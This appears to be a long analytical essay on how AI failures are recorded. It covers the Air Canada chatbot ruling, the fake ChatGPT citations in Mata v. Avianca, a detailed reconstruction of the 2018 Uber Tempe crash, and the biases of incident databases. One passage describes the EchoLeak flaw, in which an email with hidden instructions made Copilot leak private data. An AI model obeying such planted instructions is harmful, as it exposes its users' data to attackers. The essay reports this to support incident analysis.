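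The kind of AI involved, if any, is uncertain. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers made no finding on how the chatbot had produced the answer. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) described the decision as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with "pre-programmed automated tools". But this chatbot may have been such a tool itself. An editor could use the case to show who pays for a chatbot's mistake, but not to show that language models invent policies.

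The finding of negligence is also weaker than it looks, because Air Canada did not explain why customers should trust the web page more than the chatbot, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A later tribunal could distinguish the case if another company brought records of careful testing or showed that a clear warning appeared beside the answer.

The decision has very little formal weight, and no other court has to follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada AI Chatbot Decision* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of an American small claims court.

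### Mata v. Avianca

In the second case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

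Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue the point and then asked for cases that supported it. ChatGPT invented them, with judges' names and docket numbers. In one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the claim starts as a suit over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different man who could not board an overbooked flight. Schwartz looked for the full decision and could not find it, but he relied on the case anyway. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

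Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. In April Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and Mata's lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They did not admit this until 25 May. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay a penalty of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. He did not order an apology, because he thought a forced one would not be sincere.

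Under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. The lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry first. Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law" and that citing one gives no reasonable ground for changing the law. The duty continues after the filing, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again.

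The court punished the lawyers for acting in bad faith, although the popular lesson is that it punished them for using ChatGPT. Castel began by saying that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised the matter himself, without a request from Avianca, he could punish the lawyers only if he found that each had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and did not tell the court that he couldn't find it. LoDuca had checked nothing, and he had lied about being on vacation to get more time. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after the first warnings.

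A one-line lesson about AI and lawyers leaves out distinctions that could matter in a later case. A lawyer who withdraws an invented citation as soon as someone questions it could distinguish *Mata*. If the other side had asked for the penalty, however, the lawyer would have 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and after that the court could impose a penalty for unreasonable conduct without finding bad faith.

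Castel sat in a federal trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, even those on the same court. His order ranks above the small-claims decision in Moffatt but is no more binding.

### Whether fame outranked the court

Both decisions received much more attention than their rank would suggest. Business Law Today noted that *Moffatt* made headlines from the *Washington Post* to the BBC. Lawyers quickly used it to warn companies about their chatbots, and Sookman called it a "milestone" while describing the change in the law as incremental. *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation* (Khan, 2024), published two days after the decision, called the tribunal a court in its headline.

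Lawyers also made the airline's defence sound bolder than the evidence shows. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained its position, and wrote only that it was suggesting this "in effect". The best-known argument in the case is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase, and Air Canada may never have made it in those words.

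*Moffatt*'s influence is clearest in this kind of advice to companies, but *Mata* also visibly influenced judges. In December 2023, a British tax tribunal quoted Castel on the harm that fake cases do in *Harber v. HMRC*, after a taxpayer without a lawyer had relied on invented decisions. In January 2024, the federal appeals court above Castel quoted him on fake opinions in *Park v. Kim*, when it referred another lawyer for possible discipline. Trial courts in that region must follow the appeals court, so his reasoning gained an authority that his own order lacked. Federal courts in other states have posted *Mata v. Avianca* on their websites, although it does not bind them.

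It is harder to say how much of this was due to fame. Castel had called the filing of fake cases "unprecedented", and judges facing a new problem will look for the first careful decision on it, famous or not. His order is also thorough, with 51 numbered findings of fact. Publicity certainly helped other judges and lawyers hear of the case, but the later citations do not show that its fame gave it more weight.

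Fame did affect the penalty, and in this respect a cause célèbre is a poor guide to ordinary cases. When Castel considered what would deter these lawyers from reoffending, he took into account the "significant publicity" and their embarrassment. A judge who uses the $5,000 penalty as a benchmark for an unknown lawyer should allow for that lawyer not having been humiliated in public as well.

### Do vivid cases make bad rules?

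The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law for deciding a case first and working out the principle afterwards. He also warned that great cases, like hard cases, make bad law. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), suspects that the warning applies to ordinary cases too. A judge who makes a rule has to imagine all the future disputes it will cover, and the dispute in the courtroom may misrepresent the rest.

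Schauer bases this on psychological research. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic). If there was a hurricane last week, for example, they will overestimate the risk of one in the next ten years. The first example also anchors their judgment, so even people who know it is unusual do not adjust far enough away from it. It frames the issue too, because they then look for its striking features in other cases. Judges face an added pressure because the parties are waiting for a just result, and a judge may choose whatever rule delivers it.

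Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a libel case the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. An Alabama official had won a large award against the newspaper, and such awards threatened to cripple the civil rights movement. The court responded with a rule that makes it extremely hard for public officials to win libel suits. According to Schauer, no other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. He argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had simply been asked for a general one on libel, though he does not claim that the rule they wrote is wrong.

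Schauer doubts the usual reply that courts can be relied on to correct their mistakes as new cases arrive. People mostly go to court when both sides think they might win. Once a bad rule has made the outcome clear, the losing side tends to settle or give up, so the court never gets the case that would have shown its mistake. Judges may also spoil good rules, because a rule that works 99% of the time can look terrible to a court that sees only the other 1%.

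*Moffatt* fits this argument well. The customer was grieving, the sum was small and the airline's defence was weak. A rule that seems obviously right on those facts may be less attractive when a customer deliberately tricks a chatbot into promising a free flight. The dispute was also unusual. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon, and if it had offered the full refund, there would probably have been no ruling and no headlines. *Mata* is similarly a bad model for cases where an honest lawyer forgets to check a citation, because the lawyers in *Mata* lied.

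Schauer admits that he may have picked unrepresentative examples himself, and offers them only as proof that the distortion can happen. He uses Megan's Law, an American law on sex offenders named after a murdered child, to show that the distortion can affect legislators too. People who write rules without a real case in front of them may also be thinking of a misleading example from memory or imagination. Schauer sees some reason to expect that such examples distort less, since nobody has to decide them. The danger still seems serious with AI, because novels and films provide so many examples.

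He advises courts to rule narrowly, or give no reasons at all, until they have seen several cases of the same kind. The editor of a record of AI failures has even less reason to hurry, because no one is waiting for a verdict. The editor can describe a failure in full now and draw any general lesson later.

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of Schauer's diagnosis and his advice, but thinks he underrates how much common-law habits protect judges. Before deciding, judges read earlier decisions and look for analogies in their facts. This reminds them of other disputes, so the one in front of them influences them less. She argues that the practice is useful for this reason even if following precedent has no other justification. Like Schauer, she offers no data. Rachlinski, writing in the same issue of the law review, says that courts build law from the ground up, one dispute at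 a time, while legislatures build it from the top down.

Sherwin's defence works only if there are many earlier cases to read. A judge has many, but the reader of a small collection of AI failures has only those the editor chose. If the editor chose them because they were striking, comparing them will not show what an ordinary failure looks like. Before drawing a lesson from *Moffatt*, an editor could search the registers for other wrong answers by customer-service chatbots, including those that nobody took to court.

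Moral philosophy offers a more ambitious defence of reasoning from cases. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to rescue casuistry, the old practice of settling moral questions by comparing them with clear cases. Both had worked in the 1970s with an American commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members often agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed about the principles behind their agreement. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of a verdict on a clear case than of any general theory that would explain it.

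A casuist starts with a case on which nearly everyone agrees, then moves step by step to harder ones, asking at each step whether the new circumstances change the answer. This partly answers Schauer, because no single case has to supply a rule for all the others. It also suggests a better use for *Mata*. Almost nobody would defend a lawyer who keeps relying on cases that he cannot find. An editor could start there, then move to a lawyer who withdraws the cases at once, and then to someone without a lawyer who does not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

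But a casuist needs a clear starting case, and a famous case may only seem clear because people have heard one version of it so often. The casuist also needs to know what happened before comparing circumstances. *Mata* qualifies because a judge questioned the lawyers under oath and published his findings. An AI failure known only from a complaint and a company's denial can alert people to a danger worth investigating, but it gives them no settled verdict to reason from.

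## What does a full account of one failure teach that a list does not?

The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that engineers would learn from its entries, but most entries contain too little detail for that. Journalists can usually find out what happened and who suffered, but seldom what went wrong inside the system.

### What news reports leave out

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts this criticism and cites four earlier papers that made it. Unlike aviation databases, the AI databases have no specialist investigators. The AI Incident Database has tried to make up for this by collecting statements from the companies that built or used the systems, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added since this effort began had one.

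The missing detail matters because different faults can produce the same headline. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. From public information, the AI Incident Database could only attribute the remarks to "distributional bias". An investigator with the company's records might find that they were caused by the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

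Their main concern is with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. They propose that investigators look for three types of cause:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a tool that does not work or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
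- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. The term does not imply that agents think like people.

To tell these apart, investigators need logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning. They also need the exact version of the system, its change history, and details of its tools. Much of this is private, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete ones for investigators who ask. Companies would have to store the logs long enough for investigators to request them. Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. Even complete logs may not be enough, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

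EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders cannot tell from the public notices whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. These two faults might need different repairs.

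Almost all of this information is public for one famous failure, the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Because it was a road accident, federal investigators could obtain the car's data, its videos and the company's explanations.

### The Tempe crash as a Pitaval entry

A database row for this case might record that a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing the road while its safety driver watched a video. That is accurate and enough for counting failures. A Pitaval entry would add a heading, a history, each side's account, a finding and the editor's observations.

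The heading would present the crash as an instance of a wider problem. An editor could use it to ask whether companies should test unfinished machines on public roads, or whether anyone can stay alert while watching a machine that rarely fails. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concentrated on Uber's poor safety culture and the lack of rules for testing. A heading about distracted drivers would fit the same facts but lead readers to a different culprit, much as Pitaval's headings did.

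At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49 and had no home address, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 miles per hour. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and nothing blocked the view. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

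The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its sensors reported no faults. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing the label it gave her, and with each change it stopped using the record of where she had been. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
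| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
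| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it was too late to do so. The car then held back for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do in an emergency so that a false alarm would not make it brake violently. The operator received no warning during that second.

When the pause ended, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator looked up about a second before the impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

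This level of detail helps an engineer decide what to fix. Someone who knew only that the car had failed to recognise a pedestrian would probably work on recognition. The sequence suggests that the software should also keep a record of where an object has been when its label changes, a fix Uber later made.

### What each side said

The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her make notes on the test. But records show that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and that she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

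Uber had a reason for each of the decisions that left the car dependent on her:

- It introduced the one-second pause because the software raised false alarms.
- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.
- It reduced the crew from two people to one because a new tablet had made it easier to take notes, and this allowed it to put more cars on the road.

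Each reason sounds sensible by itself, and a reader who saw only one of them might side with the company. Together, the decisions removed several safeguards and left Uber relying on a person whom nobody was checking. A camera recorded her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at the recordings before the crash. The company also knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them doing so in the eleven months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

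Herzberg could not give her side, and investigators learned almost nothing about her life. They found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, but could not tell whether she had misjudged the car's speed or expected it to brake. The strip of land beside where she crossed had what looked like a brick path, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. Pitaval's form, with its two opposing parties, suits a lawsuit better than an accident whose victim is dead, so an editor would have to include what Herzberg might have seen.

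### The finding and the observations

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It named Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision and its failure to deal with operators' complacency as contributing causes. It then listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

If an editor printed only the probable cause, the crash would look like the fault of one careless employee. The part about Uber corrects that, but on its own it leaves out that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to the investigators, such a driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

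The observations could come from Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. Macrae, who studies how organisations manage risk, collected 48 public documents on the crash: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled everything in them that seemed to have played a part, grouped the labels, and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. The result was 24 patterns of risk under five headings:

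- **Structural:** a failure in one part spreads to the others. The changing labels prevented the software from predicting Herzberg's path, and the pause then delayed its response.
- **Organisational:** nobody has the job of catching mistakes. Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.
- **Technological:** the design hides dangers or limits the response to them. The software did not expect people to cross the road between crosswalks.
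- **Epistemic:** people do not learn from what they see. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and they met them routinely, but the software still did not allow for them.
- **Cultural:** shared beliefs and pressures lead people to accept more risk. Managers reportedly cared a great deal about the number of miles the cars drove.

The cultural patterns are perhaps the most interesting, but the evidence for them is weaker. The investigators had data and video to support their account of the car's behaviour, but Macrae's account of the pressure on Uber's staff relies mainly on journalists who had spoken to insiders or seen internal papers. One report quoted a manager who had advised a few days before the crash, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

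Nearly half of his documents came from the press, so the criticism of news reports needs qualifying. Journalists found out things about Uber that the federal investigators did not examine. They could also describe the technical failure once someone had investigated it. In November 2019, nearly twenty months after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported that the division had no separate safety unit and that Uber's new software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Those details came from the investigation.

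### Whether reading about failures teaches anything

The most direct evidence comes from a university classroom. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer and colleagues (2023) had students explore the database and surveyed them before and after. The students said it had shown them incidents they had never heard of, and it may also have made them think more about safety and accountability.

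The study covered one class at one institution, with no comparison class that learned about AI harms another way. The surveys recorded what students thought, so they cannot show whether any students later built safer systems. The students also used a register, so the study did not test whether one long account would have taught them more than many short ones.

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg makes a more theoretical case for depth in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). He argues that beginners follow general rules, while experts rely on close knowledge of thousands of particular cases. If he is right, people cannot become experts from rules and statistics alone. But a collection of twenty AI failures would supply only a small fraction of the cases they need, so readers would also need experience of their own.

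### What one case can prove

Organisations often have to learn from events too rare for statistical analysis. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn more from such events. People can examine one event more closely, from several points of view, or they can study events that nearly happened and imagine others that might have.

After the Tempe crash, Volvo's engineers simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles, to test how the car's ordinary emergency braking would have performed. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a separate British test on a closed track supported it. With its own braking system on, the same model of car either missed a dummy pushing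 a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

Macrae cites a police calculation that the car would have missed Herzberg if she had walked another 2.1 feet. The same faults would have existed in the software and the company, but probably no one outside Uber would have heard of them.

March and colleagues warn that none of these methods is guaranteed to produce valid knowledge. But a single case can prove that something is possible. The Tempe crash proves that software can detect a person for more than five seconds without recognizing that she is crossing the road. It also proves that a trained operator will not always catch what the software misses.

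Some cases support a broader conclusion. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether industrial solvents caused brain damage. It chose to study one workplace that followed all the safety rules, because if workers there suffered damage, workers in less careful places probably did too.

By this standard, the Tempe crash is stronger evidence about the software than about human operators. The sensors were working and the view was clear, so the software failed in fairly easy conditions. The operator was alone and practically unsupervised, and a more careful company might have kept her attention on the road. To show that the problem is general, the NTSB had to cite other research, which found that people were poor at monitoring automated systems, and worse when the systems seldom failed.

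A detailed account of the Tempe crash cannot show how often such crashes happen. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. That same year, 36,560 people died on American roads, according to the NTSB's testimony to the Senate. Comparing her death with that total would be meaningless without knowing how far test cars and human drivers had each driven.

One case cannot show how widely its lessons apply. Macrae calls his 24 patterns provisional and suggests several places to look for them, from stock-market crashes to medical software. He later applied the five headings to healthcare in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), but had to adapt and extend the framework. That is probably the right way to use a detailed case, since it can suggest what to look for elsewhere, but investigators still have to check whether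 it is there.

### Hindsight and the next accident

Readers of the Tempe entry know how it ends, and this affects how they judge the people in it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some participants nothing about the result and told each of the others that one of the four had happened. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given only the events described.

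Participants who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. The other outcomes also seemed more likely to participants who were told they had happened, even though most of the reported outcomes were false. Participants were largely unaware that this information had influenced them. This hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were.

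Hindsight may have influenced Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB. In a statement attached to the report, he called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that only the exact time and place could not have been foreseen. He had good grounds for part of this, since most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark and away from junctions, and the agency had already linked a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 to a driver's overreliance on automation. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it is much easier to see which warnings mattered after someone has died.

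An editor can reduce the bias by separating what people knew beforehand from what investigators discovered later. Uber knew about jaywalkers and about operators with phones before the crash, so criticising the company for ignoring them is fair. The software's repeated relabelling of one woman until it was too late belongs with the later discoveries, unless someone can show that Uber's engineers had seen this happen before.

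A vivid account can also lead people to guard against a repeat of the same accident and neglect other kinds. Replacing the brick path with rocks may keep pedestrians away from one stretch of North Mill Avenue, but it does nothing for the rest of the city. Some of Uber's changes were broader. It set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for a halt to testing, which could help with failures nobody has foreseen. Sometimes people fail to prevent even a repeat. Macrae points out that Teslas on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck in 2016 and again in 2019, in almost the same way.

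A list can mislead in this way too. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Anyone planning from that list might have concluded that the cars should brake less abruptly, and the one-second pause had that effect. Uber said it added the pause because of false alarms, and the investigators did not connect it with the earlier collisions. None of the 37 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, but those encounters were not on the list because they had ended safely.

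## How does outrage decide which AI failures get recorded?

Public databases have a harder problem than Uber, which knew about the safe encounters with jaywalkers that it left off its list. Their editors never learn of most of the harm that AI systems do. The chance that a given kind of case ends up in a record is called its inclusion probability. Public anger raises that chance for some failures, but so does a death, a video or a determined lawyer, and a single case often involves several of these.

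### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters, all of which a case must pass to enter a public database. Two invented cases show how the filters work. In one, a delivery robot knocks down a child outside a school in London. In the other, a program at a benefits office in a small Spanish-speaking town slightly underpays several thousand disabled people each month.

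1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody could notice it. Parents see the child fall, but the claimants do not know how much they should have received.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. The robot is obviously to blame for the fall, while a claimant who notices the shortfall will probably blame a clerk.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of the harm, and it survives. A parent films the robot. The benefits office overwrites its old calculations every few months.
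4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches somebody who reports it. The parent sends the film to a newspaper, but the office has every reason to keep quiet.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report. Its contributors read the London papers and have never heard of the town's only newspaper.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition. An injury on a particular morning clearly does, but months of small underpayments may not look like an event at all.

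Each filter applies only to the cases that passed the ones before it, so the chance of passing all six is the six chances multiplied together. Suppose cases like the robot have a 90% chance of passing each filter and cases like the underpayments have a 40% chance. Out of 1,000 harms of each kind, the database would record about 531 like the robot and four like the underpayments.

At each filter, the robot's advantage is only 2.25 to 1, but over six filters it grows to about 130 to 1. A reader of the database would conclude that dangerous robots were far more common than faulty benefits programs, though the two are equally common in this example. The figures are made up, since nobody has measured the real chances, but they show how moderate biases in the same direction can almost remove a kind of harm from the record.

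There is some evidence about individual filters. On detection, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the failures. The paper adds that a company may be unable to detect a harm spread thinly over many people, in which case detection depends on those affected speaking up.

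People often recognise that AI was involved in a failure without knowing who developed it. More than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports name Meta but not the tools that the scammers used. If nobody recognises that AI was involved, the failure is not recorded in the database at all.

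When a database collects fewer reports, AI failures can seem to have become less common. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a study on the database's own blog, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attributed a drop in reports for 2022 to the database collecting less that year rather than to fewer incidents.

Even the definition of an incident can favour dramatic cases. Sidhu and colleagues quote AIAAIC's definition as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". This excludes harms that build up slowly or stay private, however bad they are.

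Mengesha and colleagues give examples of which AI failures get recorded and which do not. Likely entries include an American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do harms that academic surveys find but the press does not.

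Collections of celebrated cases are unlikely to include, for example, a credit-scoring model that penalises people who live in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real, but no one person can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the model without anybody having described the pattern.

### Where anger comes in

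Selection by outrage is the tendency for cases that anger the public to be reported, recorded and remembered more often than equally harmful cases that do not. Outrage only partly explains why the chatbot's shocking answer is more likely to be recorded than the credit model's failure, because the answer is also easy to see, easy to blame on AI and written in English.

Anger probably has most of its effect at the fourth and fifth filters, disclosure and capture, when people decide what to pass on and what to publish. Suppose two kinds of failure each have a 0.9 chance of passing each of the other four filters. If the infuriating kind also has a 0.9 chance at both disclosure and capture, and the dull kind has only a 0.4 chance at each, then 53% of the infuriating failures and 10% of the dull ones get recorded. A fivefold difference is still a serious distortion, but it is much smaller than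 the 130 to 1 that would result if the chances differed this much at all six filters.

Publicity may also affect the earlier filters. After one famous case, other victims may realise that a program caused their own trouble, and keep the evidence. Something similar may happen in aviation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident records from many countries, cites a study of American airlines in which past accidents helped predict how many voluntary safety reports people filed later.

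### What people share, click on and print

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change for *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, the best-known study of moral anger online. They counted moral-emotional words, such as "hate", separately from words that are only moral, such as "duty", or only emotional, such as "fear". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, so a message expected to get 100 retweets without any would be expected to get about 120 with one and 144 with two. The messages spread mainly among people with the same politics.

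A later study, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, offers one explanation: people share such messages to show which side they are on, the words attract attention, and platforms then promote whatever is getting a response.

Brady and colleagues observed messages that people had already written, so they could not show that the words caused the sharing. The size of the effect is also in dispute. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) ran the same kind of analysis on other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. To show how easily the method produces spurious patterns, they used it to find that tweets with more of the letters X, Y and Z spread further. Brady and a colleague then pooled many data sets and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

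Whether negative language spreads further also depends on the subject. In tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, which followed a police killing in 2014, *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative language predicted retweets and positive language did not. In tweets that mentioned research papers on COVID-19, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word went with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no significant difference. News of an AI failure could resemble either, since a wrongful arrest is more like Ferguson and a paper on error rates in medical software is more like the COVID research.

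Experiments give firmer evidence about clicks. The website Upworthy used to show randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story to see which did best. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 22,000 of these experiments, with about 105,000 versions of the stories. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the wording must have caused the difference.

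An increase of 2.3% is small, but an editor who pursues it in every story will soon make the whole website more negative. The experiments are evidence that bad news attracts readers, but they give less support to the pull of outrage than people often assume. When Robertson and colleagues looked at particular emotions, sad words raised clicks, joyful and fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no detectable effect. Readers of one website in the 2010s may also not be typical.

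Finding out what newspapers leave out requires a list of events independent of newspapers, which clicks and retweets don't provide. Deaths are one of the few subjects with such a list. In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) compared coverage in two American newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, with official statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murderers did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, or roughly 300 times as many per death. The articles about murders were also more than twice as long.

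Drama seems to be enough to get heavy news coverage, even without outrage. Outrage could explain why the newspapers covered murder more than emphysema, since murder makes people angry and emphysema usually does not. But they also gave heavy coverage to tornadoes, fires and drownings, where there is often nobody to be angry with. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research on negative views of human nature, lists three features that make a story more prominent in the news: how negative, large and unexpected it is. Outrage is not on the list, although outrageous stories tend to be at least negative and unexpected.

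None of this research is about AI failures. It makes it likely that infuriating failures are shared and printed more often than dull ones, but it doesn't show how much more often. It also covers only some of the steps by which a failure gets recorded. Twitter users and Upworthy's visitors were choosing among things already published, and a contributor to the AI Incident Database may choose differently, perhaps submitting a tedious report because everyone else has ignored it.

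### Availability cascades

A case can also become more famous because people are already talking about it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this process an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It relies on the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut that Schauer thinks can mislead judges. People who often hear about a danger think it is common, so they talk about it more, and others then hear about it even more often.

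A cascade keeps going because people who know little about a danger take other people's concern as evidence that it is real, and because people who have doubts may keep them to themselves to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case.

Kuran and Sunstein's leading example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s residents and reporters made it a national scandal. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the fear grew far beyond what the medical evidence supported. They accept that a cascade can also draw attention to a wrongly neglected danger, so a cascade alone does not show that the fear is mistaken.

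The databases can themselves become part of a cascade. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. The AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was the blog post, which was informal and based largely on news reports. The OECD's monitor scans the news for such articles and could in principle record this one as a new event.

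Attention can also rise as danger falls. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, van der Meer and colleagues found that news coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while the accidents became rarer. Crashes were presumably bigger news when people no longer expected them. Anyone counting articles might have thought that flying was getting more dangerous.

With AI, it is unclear whether the count of incidents over time is skewed upward or downward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each routine failure less newsworthy. According to the study, the second effect is probably much stronger, which would mean the database misses a growing share of incidents.

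### Signs of skew in the AI records

The AI Incident Database attaches every article it receives to the incident concerned, and Richards and colleagues counted between one and 58 reports per incident. They warn against treating these counts as a measure of media attention, because a single energetic contributor has often added most of the reports. One contributor described ending the search for more articles when they contained nothing new, or when time ran out. An incident with 58 reports was surely not obscure, but one with three may also have been famous if its contributor stopped searching early.

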